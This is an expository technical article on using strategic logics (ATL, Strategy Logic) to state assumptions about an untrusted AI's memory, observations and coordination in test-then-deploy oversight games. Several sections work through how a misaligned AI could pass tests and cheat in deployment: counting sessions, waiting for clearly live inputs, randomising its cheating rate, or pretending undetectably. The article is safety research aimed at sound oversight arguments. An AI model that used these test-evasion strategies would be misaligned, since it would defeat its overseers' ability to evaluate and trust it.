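# Modelling an untrusted AI's limits on memory and coordination in strategic logic

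## Strategic logic and the terms it needs

Strategic logic is a family of formal languages for describing what an agent or group of agents can bring about no matter what everyone else does. Computer scientists built these languages to check systems with many interacting parts, such as memory protocols in multiprocessor computers or teams of robots. The languages also suit the AI safety question of what an AI system could bring about if nobody may assume that it behaves well. Such a system is called an *untrusted model*.

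Suppose a company runs one untrusted model in many separate sessions. Some are tests, and the company switches the model off if it misbehaves in one. The others are real work, where misbehaviour does damage. Each session is an *instance*, one run of the model with its own context, and several instances may share the same weights (the numbers learned in training). Whether we can prove that the model cannot behave well under test and then do harm in use depends on whether it carries anything over from one session to the next and whether it can tell a test from real work. A modeller using strategic logic has to specify both.

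### One overseer, one AI, four states

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced the logic ATL and the models it describes, called *game structures*. A game structure consists of states, agents, the actions open to each agent in each state, and a rule δ that gives the next state for each *joint action*, which is one simultaneous action per agent. If agents 1 to k choose actions a₁, …, aₖ in state q, the next state is δ(q, a₁, …, aₖ). Each state also has labels for the basic statements that are true there.

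The company's situation fits into four states and two agents, an overseer and an AI:

| State | AI's actions | Overseer's actions | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | comply, cheat | grade | comply leads to live; cheat leads to off |
| live | comply, cheat | keep, retest | cheat leads to harm; comply leads to live if the overseer keeps, to test if the overseer retests |
| off | wait | wait | off, for ever |
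| harm | wait | wait | harm, for ever |

One good test is enough for release here, which is lenient towards the AI but keeps the table short. Every state except harm is labelled *safe*. The table gives only the transitions between states, without probabilities or motives.

An *observation* is what an agent sees of a state, and two states with the same observation are *indistinguishable* to that agent. Suppose the overseer sees everything, but the AI sees only "a session" in both the test and live states. The AI then cannot tell the two states apart. Formally, each agent i has a relation ~ᵢ linking the states it cannot tell apart. The usual definition also requires linked states to offer the agent the same actions, because otherwise an AI could recognise a test from the actions available there.

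### Strategies, outcomes and formulas

A *run* is an infinite sequence of states, each reached from the previous one by some joint action. A *strategy* gives one agent an action for every situation it may meet, and a coalition's strategy consists of one strategy per member. The *outcomes* of a strategy are the runs that are possible when the coalition follows it and the other agents may act in any way. If the AI starts in test and plans to comply there and cheat in live, the only outcome is test, live, harm, harm and so on. If it plans to always comply, there are infinitely many outcomes, because the overseer may keep or retest at each turn.

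Statements about a run use *temporal operators*. X p ("next") is true of a run if p holds in its second state. G p ("always") is true if p holds in every state, and F p ("eventually") is true if p holds in at least one state, including the first. The formula p U q ("until") is true if q holds in some state and p holds in every state before that one.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) puts a coalition in double angle brackets in front of such a statement. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G safe means that the agents in A have a strategy that keeps things safe forever, whatever the others do. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm means that they have a strategy that eventually makes harm happen, whatever the others do. A formula of this kind is true when there *exists* a strategy for A such that *all* its outcomes satisfy the statement after the brackets. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023) give everyday examples in *Assume-Guarantee Verification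 of Strategic Ability*. ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩G ¬fatality means that an autonomous cab can drive so that nobody is ever killed, and ⟨⟨taxi, passg⟩⟩F destination means that the cab and passenger together can reach their destination.

Suppose for now that the AI can see which state it is in. Then ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩X harm is true in live, since cheating there does immediate damage, and false in test. ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm is true in both. ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G safe is false in both, because no choice of keep or retest stops an AI that cheats in live. But ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G safe is also true in both, because the AI could comply forever. ATL formulas describe what an agent is able to do, and an agent can be able both to do harm and to avoid it in the same state.

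If ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm is false, then for every strategy of the AI there is at least one run, with some behaviour of the others, in which harm never comes. Harm may still be possible. ATL writes this as ⟦AI⟧G safe, read as "the AI cannot avoid a run that stays safe". This is much weaker than ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G safe, which means that the overseer has a strategy under which *no* run is harmful. Sometimes neither side can guarantee its goal. Alur and colleagues give a structure in which two players each pick 1 or 2 at the same moment and the result depends on whether the picks match. In an oversight version of this game, the AI tampers with one of two logs while the overseer inspects one, and harm follows if the overseer inspects the wrong one. The AI has no strategy that guarantees harm and the overseer has none that guarantees safety, because ATL requires a strategy to succeed against every possible reply,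 including a lucky guess. In games where only one player has a choice at a time and everyone sees the state, one side always has a winning strategy.

Small changes to the overseer can also change the result. If the overseer has a second action in test, *hold*, which repeats the test whenever the AI complies, then ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G safe becomes true in test, because the overseer can hold for ever. This guarantee is worthless to the company, which never gets to use its model. A modeller can rule such behaviour out with a *fairness constraint*, which discards runs in which an agent neglects some available action for ever. If the constraint makes the overseer eventually release the AI, an AI that sees the state can again force harm. The same reversal occurs in Alur and colleagues' example of a train and a gate controller. The train cannot force its way through while the controller may refuse every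 request, but it can once a sufficiently strong fairness constraint excludes endless refusal.

### Four ways to read the same formula

So far the AI has been able to see more of the state than the example intended. *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall* (Schobbens, 2004) is the usual reference for the four standard *semantics*, which are rules for which strategies count when evaluating ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Each has a two-letter name. The first letter is I for perfect information or i for imperfect information. The second is R for perfect recall, where a strategy may depend on everything the agent has observed so far, or r for *memoryless* strategies, which depend only on what the agent observes now.

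With small i, strategies must also be *uniform*, which means they choose the same action wherever the agent has the same information. A memoryless agent's strategy must therefore choose the same action in q and q′ if q ~ᵢ q′. For an agent with recall, the condition applies to whole histories, and two histories are indistinguishable if they have the same length and look the same to the agent at each step.

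Here is the verdict on ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm, starting in test, in the original four-state structure without *hold*:

| Semantics | The AI's action may depend on | Can the AI force harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Ir | the current state | yes |
| IR | all states so far | yes |
| ir | the current observation | no |
| iR | all observations so far | yes |

The first two rows are the case already worked through, in which the AI complies in test and cheats in live. Under ir the AI cannot use this plan, because it prescribes different actions in two states that look alike. The AI has only two uniform memoryless plans for a session, and both fail. Always complying never causes harm, and always cheating gets the AI switched off when it cheats in the test. Under iR the AI wins again by counting sessions. It complies in the first and cheats in the second, which is always live after a good test. The AI, as a coalition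 of one, therefore has a winning strategy with recall but not without it, in the same structure and for the same formula.

The formula is the same in every row. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) points out that ATL and its relatives do not themselves specify what abilities an agent has, and that the semantics supplies them from outside. A claim such as "the checker found ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm false" is therefore incomplete without the two letters. The letters restrict only the agents inside the brackets, so all other agents may still produce any sequence of actions.

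Even the two-letter labels can be defined in more than one way. The AI in the last row wins because it can count its sessions. They all look alike, but one session and two sessions are histories of different length, so it may treat them differently. Mikulski and colleagues, who work with asynchronous agents, define recall so that repeating the same local state adds nothing to the history. Under their version of iR, if the AI's own state is the same in both sessions, it cannot tell one session from two and loses.

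*Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) adds a second refinement by separating *objective* ability, where a workable strategy exists, from *subjective* ability, where the agent could also identify it. For subjective ability, the same strategy must succeed from every state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. In the example, the AI starts in test but cannot tell whether it started in test or live. Had it started in live, the overseer could have called it back for a test just as it was about to cheat. No single plan works from both starting states, so the AI has the objective ability to do harm but not the subjective ability. Objective ability is the cautious choice for a safety argument, because an AI that finds the right plan by luck does the same damage as one that could identify it.

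If the AI has perfect information, memory makes no difference in ATL proper. Every temporal operator there must directly follow a coalition operator, and Bulling and Jamroga show that every formula then has the same truth value in every state under memoryless (Ir) and perfect-recall (IR) strategies. The larger language ATL\* lifts that restriction, so one coalition can pursue a combination of temporal goals, and memory can then matter even with perfect information. For example, ⟨⟨AI, overseer⟩⟩(X live ∧ F test) says that the AI and the overseer can together ensure one more live session and a test at some later point. Starting in live, they can do this with recall if the AI complies and the overseer keeps the first time and retests the second. A memoryless overseer must choose the same action every time the state is live. If it keeps, the test never comes, and if it retests, the extra live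 session never comes.

Recall can also be partial. With *bounded recall*, a strategy can depend only on the last k observations. With *finite memory*, a machine with finitely many internal states runs the strategy. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) adds the letter F for finite memory.

### Strategy Logic

In ATL, the brackets ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ mean that coalition A has some strategy, but they don't name it, so the formula can't refer to it again. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) note in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* that when one coalition is nested directly inside another, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩⟨⟨B⟩⟩F harm, the inner brackets start the choice of strategies afresh and the outer ones have no effect.

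*Strategy Logic* gives strategies names. Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, sets out its syntax briefly. To the temporal operators it adds ∃x ("there is a strategy x"), ∀x ("for every strategy x") and a *binding* (a, x), which means "agent a follows strategy x". Under perfect information and recall, the ATL formula ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm becomes

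∃x ∀y (AI, x)(overseer, y) F harm.

This means that there is a strategy x such that for every strategy y, if the AI follows x and the overseer follows y, harm eventually happens. The formula splits what the brackets expressed into four parts, which the modeller can rearrange. Changing the order of the quantifiers changes the question. For example, ∀x ∃y (AI, x)(overseer, y) G safe means that for each plan of the AI there is some reply that stays safe. This is the weak guarantee AIG safe from above, which would help only an overseer who knew the AI's plan beforehand.

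Names also make it possible to use one strategy twice. Suppose two instances of a model, AI₁ and AI₂, act side by side. The formula

∃x ∀y (AI₁, x)(AI₂, x)(overseer, y) F harm

binds both to the same x, so the question is whether they can force harm while following a single plan. Replace the second x by a separate strategy z, with its own ∃z in front, and each instance may have a plan of its own. Beutner and Finkbeiner call this *strategy sharing*. ATL\* cannot require it.

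The other thing Malvone holds against ATL\* is that it is poorly suited to expressing a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Strategy Logic can write one down directly. If the AI has goal g and the overseer goal h, strategies x and y are in equilibrium when

((∃z (AI, z)(overseer, y) g) → (AI, x)(overseer, y) g) ∧ ((∃z (AI, x)(overseer, z) h) → (AI, x)(overseer, y) h).

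The first half means that if any strategy z would reach the AI's goal against y, then x already does. The second half is the same condition for the overseer. Both x and y appear several times, and ATL cannot express that each occurrence refers to the same strategy.

### Model checking

*Model checking* is deciding by algorithm whether a formula holds in a given model. For ATL with perfect information, the algorithm is short enough to run by hand. It works backwards using one operation, Pre(A, S), which returns the set of states from which coalition A can ensure that the *next* state is in the set S.

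To check ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm in the original structure, the algorithm starts with the set {harm}. It adds live, because the AI can reach harm from there by cheating, and then test, because the AI can reach live from there by complying. It does not add off, which leads only to itself. Another round adds no state, so the algorithm stops with {test, live, harm}. To check ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G safe, it starts with the safe states {test, live, off} and removes states instead. It removes live because the overseer cannot keep the AI from cheating there, and then test because a complying AI moves from there to live. Only off remains, so the overseer can guarantee safety only once the AI is off.

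The running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, so it is short for the four-state structure, which has eight transitions. But modellers rarely list states individually. They describe a system by its variables, and Alur and colleagues point out that the number of states is typically exponential in the size of such a description. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 states, and twenty give more than a million.

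The backward method fails under imperfect information because it chooses an action for each state separately. In the example, it chose "comply" for test and "cheat" for live, but an AI that cannot tell the two states apart cannot carry out that combination. The method relies on splitting a long-term goal into a good first move and a suitable continuation, which works with perfect information. Bulling and Jamroga stress that properties of this kind may fail when the semantics changes. A checker then has to examine whole strategies, and there are at least exponentially many of them.

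Computer scientists sort problems by how much work they take as the input grows. A problem is in *P* if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. It is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence may take far longer. It is in *PSPACE* if some algorithm solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. A problem is *complete* for one of these classes if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. Model checking for ATL ranges from P under perfect information to undecidable under iR. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Tiplea, 2011) proves the iR result.

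## Listing the assumptions about the AI

The modelling starts with a list of separate assumptions about the AI. A developer defending a series of tests might write that "the model is stateless and cannot collude", but no algorithm can check that sentence as it stands, because it combines several claims that belong in different parts of a game structure or formula. "Stateless" may mean that the AI forgets everything when a session ends, or only that its weights stay the same. "Cannot collude" may mean that two instances cannot exchange messages, that they have no common plan, or that they would fail to find a *focal point*, an option that separate agents pick without communicating because each expects the others to pick it.

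*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the result depends on such details. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, releases it if it wrote secure code in every one, and then uses it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once in use. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code on a fixed 1% of inputs, passing every test lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned to below 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant can choose its behaviour and knows which inputs are tests, it passes them all and the company learns nothing. If it can choose its behaviour but cannot tell tests from real use, it has to choose one probability of writing insecure code for all inputs. If it gains only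 from insecure code written in real use, its best choice is 1/1,001. It then has about a 37% chance of passing every test and, if it passes, writes about ten pieces of insecure code in use.

The third version requires three assumptions about the assistant: tests look like real use to it, it remembers nothing from one input to the next, and it can randomise. Kovařík and colleagues combine the first two by assuming that it cannot tell tests from real use "by any means, including recalling its testing once deployed". But the first can hold without the second. An assistant that saw no difference between the inputs, but could count them and knew the number of tests, would comply 1,000 times and then act however it chose.

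### Six claims and where they go

The list needs at least six entries. The last column gives what the modeller assumes, perhaps without noticing, by entering nothing.

| Question about the AI | Example of a claim | Formal part | If left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an instance see? | Tests look like real use | Observation function | The AI sees the whole state |
| What does it keep within a session? | It can read the whole session so far | Strategy type: memoryless, bounded recall, finite memory or perfect recall | No default; the modeller must pick one |
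| What survives between sessions? | Later sessions cannot read earlier notes | State variable for the stored information | The world holds no notes |
| What do copies share? | All instances follow one policy | Sharing constraint: several agents bound to one strategy | Each instance may have its own plan |
| What can copies send each other? | Instances exchange no messages | Channel: actions that send, observations that receive | No messages, but a joint plan made beforehand |
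| Can it randomise? | The same input may lead to different actions | Randomised strategy | Choices are deterministic |

An instance's observations include whatever it can find out by acting. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) assumes that players cannot tell a simulation of their game from the real thing. One objection is that a capable agent could always run some randomly chosen experiment that exposes the simulation. The paper replies only that indistinguishability should be possible in practice under certain conditions. An assumption about what the AI sees therefore has to cover what it would see after any action open to it, including actions that no tester expects.

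The claim that the AI "usually cannot tell" a test from real use is a separate assumption. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' models, some inputs give no clue, while others contain something that could occur only in a test or only in real use. The observation function then has three values: test, live and unclear. If clearly live inputs occur often enough, a misaligned AI can comply until it sees one. It then never fails a test, however many the company runs.

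The two entries on memory are easy to confuse because strategic logic has no notion of a session. Recall covers the whole run, which may contain many sessions. The AI with recall in the four-state example won by counting its sessions, which an instance that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones could not do. To model an AI that can read everything in the current session and then loses it, a modeller can make the transcript a state variable that the AI can see, empty it when the session ends, and allow only memoryless strategies.

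The assumption that "nothing survives between sessions" also needs a stated boundary. *MemAudit* (2026), a method for auditing the long-term memory of AI agents, keeps an agent's memory through all of one user's tasks and clears it before the next user. For such an agent, the assumption holds only between sessions with different users.

Modellers can often represent several copies of an AI as a single player who forgets. In the simplest game of Kovařík and colleagues, the evaluator tests one copy and deploys another, but the game models both as one AI player who cannot recall the test. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same translation for teams whose members cannot communicate. One player acts for everybody and, when acting for one member, has forgotten what the others saw. The choice between one player and several affects the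 sharing constraint, because uniformity already makes one forgetful player act the same way in both roles, whereas two agents are sure to do so only if the formula binds them to the same strategy.

Leaving the communication channel out of the model does not stop instances from coordinating. ⟨⟨AI₁, AI₂⟩⟩F harm is true if some pair of strategies forces harm, regardless of how the two instances came to hold matching strategies. The formula therefore assumes a perfect joint plan, and modelling instances without one requires a separate constraint. Published control evaluations, which test whether safety measures hold up against an AI that works against them, differ on this point. Some assume isolated instances, while others grant the perfect coordination that Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* discusses.

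Whether an AI can randomise depends partly on settings that the company controls. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words from the text that a decoding rule picks using them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, while sampling draws one at random. An AI can also randomise over a run in two ways. A *behavioural* strategy makes a new random choice at each decision, while a *mixed* strategy draws a complete plan once and follows it. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their models of forgetful agents because the agent would have to remember which plan it drew.

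Letting the AI randomise does not change whether ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm is true, because the formula requires a strategy that leads to harm in every outcome, including those from unlucky draws. This assumption matters when we ask how likely harm is. In the game with two logs, an AI that picks one at random succeeds half the time.

### Three layers of memory

Lin also distinguishes three places where a deployed language model's information can be stored. *Parametric memory* is the information stored in the weights during training. *Contextual memory* is the text in the current input, such as the conversation so far and any documents the product has fetched. It lasts only while that text stays within the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. *External memory* consists of logs, user profiles, documents and search indexes that the product stores outside the model and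 selectively copies into the input. Lin uses "stateless" to mean only that the weights stay fixed while people use the model, so a stateless product can still bring last month's conversation into today's.

The weights affect what copies of the AI have in common, the context window affects what an instance retains within a session, and external stores affect what is retained between sessions. Over a longer period, the weights can also carry information from one session to another, since a company may train the next version on logs of earlier sessions.

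ChatGPT keeps an external store by default for most users. OpenAI added memory in April 2024, at first only for details that users asked ChatGPT to remember. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, since April 2025 it can also draw on all of a user's past conversations, unless the user turns this off or uses Temporary Chat. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system introduced in 2026, in which a background process goes through many conversations and compiles the information that later conversations start with. OpenAI released this system first on two paid plans in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and free accounts within weeks.

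Defaults vary even within this product. Popular Science's *How to turn off ChatGPT memory* describes memories as on by default, but BGR reported that in the EU saved memories were off until the user switched them on. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* lists the newer memory as off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated Enterprise workspaces, though administrators can make it available. Users can also confine memory to a project, so that chats in the project can refer to one another but not to conversations outside it.

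Other assistants need the same check. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT’s memory can now reference all past conversations* called memory a feature of most chat platforms in 2025 and gave Google's Gemini as an example, but a platform can have the feature without it being on. For an agent that a company builds itself, the surrounding software determines what is stored and what is put back into the input. The list entry should therefore name the product, account type and settings for both the tests and real use. If memory is off in the tests but on in real sessions, the two may also look different to the AI, and then the claim about observation fails too.

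### The test-then-deploy example

Tewolde and colleagues give a small decision problem in which a modeller can vary these claims. An overseer, whom they call the simulator, may test an AI up to twice before deploying it. Before each test, a random draw determines whether the overseer runs the test (probability 4/5) or deploys the AI immediately (probability 1/5). If the AI behaves badly in a test, the game ends. If it behaves well in both tests, the overseer deploys it. The AI acts once after deployment, and *harm* means that it behaves badly in that action.

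An AI that behaves well in every test faces

- no test with probability 1/5 = 0.20,
- one test with probability 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.16,
- two tests with probability 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.64.

The caption to the paper's diagram gives the 4/5 probability of testing and the limit of two tests. The main text adds that a probability parameter decides whether the overseer tests the AI "yet another time", so there is a fresh draw before each test. With a single draw for both tests, the probabilities of zero, one and two tests would have been 0.20, 0 and 0.80. An AI that behaves badly may face fewer tests, because its first failure ends the game.

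The AI receives a payoff of 10 for behaving badly in deployment, 1 for behaving well there, and 0 if it fails a test. These payoffs make it misaligned and help predict what it would do, but ATL formulas don't include them.

Here is the example as a game structure, with *comply* and *cheat* for good and bad behaviour:

| State | AI's actions | Overseer's actions | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
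| start | wait | test, deploy | test leads to test 1; deploy leads to live |
| test 1 | comply, cheat | test, deploy | cheat leads to off; comply leads to test 2 if the overseer tests, to live if the overseer deploys |
| test 2 | comply, cheat | wait | comply leads to live; cheat leads to off |
| live | comply, cheat | wait | comply leads to done; cheat leads to harm |
| off, done, harm | wait | wait | the same state, for ever |

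Unlike the four-state structure, this one lets an AI reach deployment without any test, and the AI acts only once in deployment. It has the same two actions in test 1, test 2 and live, so a modeller may link these three states as indistinguishable. In the paper's decision tree, the AI may act at five points: test 1, test 2, and deployment after zero, one or two tests. The structure merges the three deployment points into live because the same things can follow from each.

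The 4/5 no longer appears in the model because the rule δ is deterministic. The random draw has become a choice by the overseer, so ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm now holds only if the AI has a strategy that leads to harm however many tests the overseer runs. To calculate how likely harm is, a modeller has to restore the random draw and attach probabilities to the transitions.

Tewolde and colleagues fill in the list with strict assumptions. All five decision points look the same to the AI, and it cannot tell whether it has already faced the same decision in this run, a condition known as *absentmindedness*. It has no memory store or communication channel, but it may randomise afresh at each decision. A single player makes every decision, so tested and deployed copies necessarily share one strategy.

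The example also assumes that the overseer never misses bad behaviour in a test. Kovařík and colleagues relax this assumption in their own model by adding an action, *pretend*, which serves a misaligned AI's ends as well as possible without any risk of detection. Pretending looks the same as complying to the evaluator but serves the AI better, so a misaligned AI never complies. The test-then-deploy example has no such action, so any bound on harm derived from it covers only misbehaviour that a test would reveal.

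## Deciding whether the AI is an unrestricted opponent or a player with limited information

A modeller can specify all of the AI's limits correctly and still get a verdict that doesn't depend on them, because ATL requires uniform strategies only from the agents inside the brackets. If the AI is outside, as in ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G safe, it is an *unrestricted opponent*: the checker considers every sequence of moves open to it, including sequences that only an AI able to see the true state could plan. If the AI is inside, as in ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm, its limits do affect the verdict, but the formula is about what the AI can guarantee, while a safety argument usually depends on what the overseer can prevent.

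### Inside and outside the brackets

The difference comes from the definition of an outcome. For agents with recall, *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018) requires only that each coalition member plays the action its strategy prescribes at each step, and puts no condition on the other agents' actions. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* that the same holds for memoryless strategies, since an ATL coalition fixes uniform strategies only for its own members and leaves everyone else unrestricted.

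In the test-then-deploy example, suppose that test 1, test 2 and live all look the same to the AI, and that the overseer tests once and then deploys. In one run of the structure, the AI complies in test 1 and cheats in live. A deterministic AI without memory could not produce this run, because it does the same thing in both states. The run still counts against ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G safe, which is therefore false under both ir and iR. Because the AI is outside the brackets, switching between ir and iR changes only what the *overseer* may remember.

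### Three claims about harm

A safety argument could rest on any of these claims, listed from strongest to weakest:

- *Harm is impossible.* No run contains harm. In ATL this is ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩G safe, with nobody in the brackets.
- *Harm is preventable.* The overseer has a strategy that is safe against every uniform strategy of the AI. In Strategy Logic this is ∃y ∀x (overseer, y)(AI, x) G safe, where x ranges only over uniform strategies.
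- *Harm is unforceable.* The AI has no uniform strategy that guarantees harm. In ATL this is ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm.

In the test-then-deploy example, harm is clearly possible, since the overseer may deploy at once and the AI may cheat.

Whether the AI can force harm depends on what it can see. An AI that sees the state can comply in both tests and cheat in live. This strategy leads to harm however many tests the overseer runs. An AI that cannot see the state doesn't know whether its first session is test 1 or live. If it complies and the session is live, it has missed its only chance to cause harm. If it cheats and the session is a test, the overseer switches it off. Recall doesn't help, because the AI has seen nothing before its first session that would distinguish the two.

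Whether the overseer can prevent harm also depends on the AI's memory. A deterministic AI that neither sees the state nor remembers anything has only two plans, always comply and always cheat. An overseer who runs at least one test is safe against both. An AI with recall can also comply once and then cheat, or comply twice and then cheat. Cheating at once leads to harm if the overseer runs no tests, and these two plans lead to harm if the overseer runs one or two tests respectively, so the AI has a harmful plan whatever the overseer decides.

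| Claim | AI sees only "a session", no memory, deterministic | AI sees only "a session", perfect recall | AI sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is impossible | false | false | false |
| Harm is preventable | true | false | false |
| Harm is unforceable | true | true | false |

The middle column shows that harm can be likely even when it is unforceable. An AI with recall that complies twice and then cheats does harm whenever there are two tests, which has a probability of 64% with the draws in the example. Harm counts as unforceable only because this plan fails if there are fewer tests. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) contains a more extreme case, a game in which a player has no strategy that is sure to win but can win with probability 1 by randomising. The game with two logs also has this property if a correct inspection merely starts another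 round. An AI that picks a log at random each round will eventually succeed with probability 1, although no strategy rules out an endless series of unlucky picks.

Even if the AI cannot force harm, the overseer may not have a safe strategy. *How Good Is a Strategy in a Game With Nature?* (2020) notes that when players have imperfect information, neither may have a winning strategy in a game about reaching some target, even if the game is finite. The middle column covers this case, where the AI cannot force harm and the overseer cannot prevent it.

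In one case, the company only needs to know that the AI cannot guarantee harm. If the AI is deterministic and no other agent or random draw affects what happens, each of its strategies produces exactly one run, so an AI that cannot guarantee harm cannot cause it at all. Once the overseer has a choice to make, an AI that cannot guarantee harm may still be able to cause it.

### Partial binding

The claim that harm is preventable restricts both the overseer and the AI, so expressing it requires a logic that can bind both to strategies. Ordinary Strategy Logic has the opposite limitation to ATL, because every agent must have a strategy before a temporal statement can be evaluated. If the logic allows only uniform memoryless strategies, that restriction applies to every agent, including those about whom the modeller wants to assume nothing.

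He and colleagues solve this with *partial binding*, which lets some agents follow named strategies while others stay free. They add an operator (a, ?), which releases agent a from any strategy, and they put **A** in front of a temporal statement to mean "on every run that the current bindings allow". A modeller can then write the overseer's claim in two ways:

∃y (overseer, y)(AI, ?) **A** G safe

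∃y ∀x (overseer, y)(AI, x) **A** G safe

With (AI, ?), the formula means the same as ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G safe under ir, and it is false in the test-then-deploy example. With (AI, x), it means that harm is preventable, and it is true in the same example because strategies in this logic are deterministic and memoryless.

Partial binding also lets the modeller make different assumptions about different agents. If the model includes users who decide which tasks the AI receives, the modeller can bind the AI to a uniform strategy and leave the users unbound. The safety claim then assumes a limit on the AI but nothing about the users. For models that list every state, allowing partial binding does not change the complexity class of the check.

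*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) attaches an observation to each strategy rather than to each agent. Its translation of ATL\* formulas binds every agent to a strategy and gives agents outside the coalition strategies with perfect information. The translation is correct because strategies in this logic have perfect recall.

Such a translation changes the meaning for memoryless strategies, as He and colleagues point out. An AI that sees the state but remembers nothing is still restricted. In the four-state structure from the first section, it must do the same thing every time it is in the live state, so it cannot comply in one live session and cheat in a later one. Against such an AI, an overseer starting in the live state could "guarantee" that harm comes in the first session or never. An unrestricted AI breaks this guarantee by complying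 once and cheating later.

### Why limited information rarely removes a run

The table shows no difference between an AI with recall and an AI that sees the state when the claim is that harm is preventable. This is true in general. If the AI has perfect recall and its history grows with every step, any run that an unrestricted AI could produce also fits some uniform strategy. The argument takes four steps:

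1. Pick any run, and write down what the AI observes and does at each step.
2. Compare the AI's information at two different steps of the run. The later history is longer, so the AI can tell them apart. It never has the same information twice in one run.
3. Define a strategy that prescribes, for each of these histories and all histories that look the same, the action the AI took in the run. For all other histories, let it prescribe some default action, the same one wherever the histories look alike.
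4. The strategy is uniform. If the other agents act as they did in the original run, it reproduces that run exactly.

Maubert, Pinchinat and Bozzelli (2011), in *Opacity Issues in Games with Imperfect Information*, credit this point to the computer scientist John Reif. Berthon and colleagues use the same construction to show, in a proof about Nash equilibria, that once everyone else's strategy is fixed, a player who can reach a goal with perfect information can also reach it with a uniform strategy.

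An overseer's strategy that is safe against every uniform strategy with recall is also safe against an unrestricted opponent. Each uniform strategy restricts the AI, but every run is allowed by at least one of them. Making tests look like real use therefore doesn't help an overseer who needs a guarantee against an AI with recall. The AI doesn't need to know which plan will work, because the guarantee fails if any of its possible plans happens to work against what the overseer does.

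In step 2, the AI only has to know how many steps have passed, so an AI with a clock and no other memory could also produce any run. In a related result, *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* shows that the opponent of a player with imperfect information needs only a strategy that counts steps, without the full history, to defeat a strategy that is not sure to win. The argument fails under Mikulski and colleagues' definition of recall, because an AI that sees several identical sessions in a row may then have the same information in each.

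The order of the quantifiers also matters. Harm is preventable if some overseer strategy stops it whatever the AI does, so a harmful AI strategy only has to succeed against the one overseer strategy chosen to refute this claim. Harm is unforceable if no single AI strategy causes it against every overseer strategy. An AI with recall cannot force harm in this sense because it must act the same way in its first session whether that session is a test or real use.

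Longer formulas can combine the two situations. Berthon and colleagues describe three players with different security clearances, where the lowest and highest work together against the one in between. If the highest-clearance player may choose a strategy after the adversary has fixed one, the adversary's limited view can matter even with recall.

#### One compulsory test

A smaller version of the example shows which assumptions do remove runs. In this version, the overseer always gives the AI exactly one test and then deploys it if it complied. The AI cannot tell the test from the deployment. The illustration below is worked out from the definitions and is not a published result.

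A deterministic AI without memory can never do harm here, because it would have to comply first and cheat afterwards, and it can't tell the two decisions apart. The same is true of the four-state structure under ir, for the same reason.

If the AI remembers that it has already had one session, it can comply in the first and cheat in the second. The test is compulsory, so harm is certain. If the AI remembers nothing but can randomise afresh at each decision, it can cheat with some probability p each time. It then passes the test with probability 1 − p and does harm with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one in four. Harm is therefore possible again, but less likely than with memory.

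In any game structure, if a memoryless AI gives each available action a nonzero probability, every finite run has some chance of occurring, provided the other agents take the actions that run requires. Limited information then makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Limiting the AI's information rules out a run only if the run requires the AI to act differently at two points where its strategy must prescribe the same action. For a single deterministic AI, this happens when it has no memory or too little to tell the two points apart. It can also happen with perfect recall if several copies must share one strategy, because a tested copy and a deployed copy with the same history must then act alike.

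The choice of formula also matters in the compulsory test. Even for the deterministic AI without memory, ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩G safe is false, because the structure still contains the run in which the AI complies and then cheats. The formula ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm under ir gives the right verdict here, because the overseer has no choice to make and each AI strategy produces one run. If the overseer could choose how many tests to run, that formula would not be enough, and the modeller would need the version with both agents bound.

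#### Goals about what the AI knows

The run-by-run argument assumes that the goal depends only on which states the run visits. Maubert and colleagues study a different kind of goal, which they call *opacity*, where a guardian tries to keep a robber from ever being certain that the current state is a secret one. The guardian can treat the robber as able to make any moves, but the model must still include the robber's observations because the goal depends on them.

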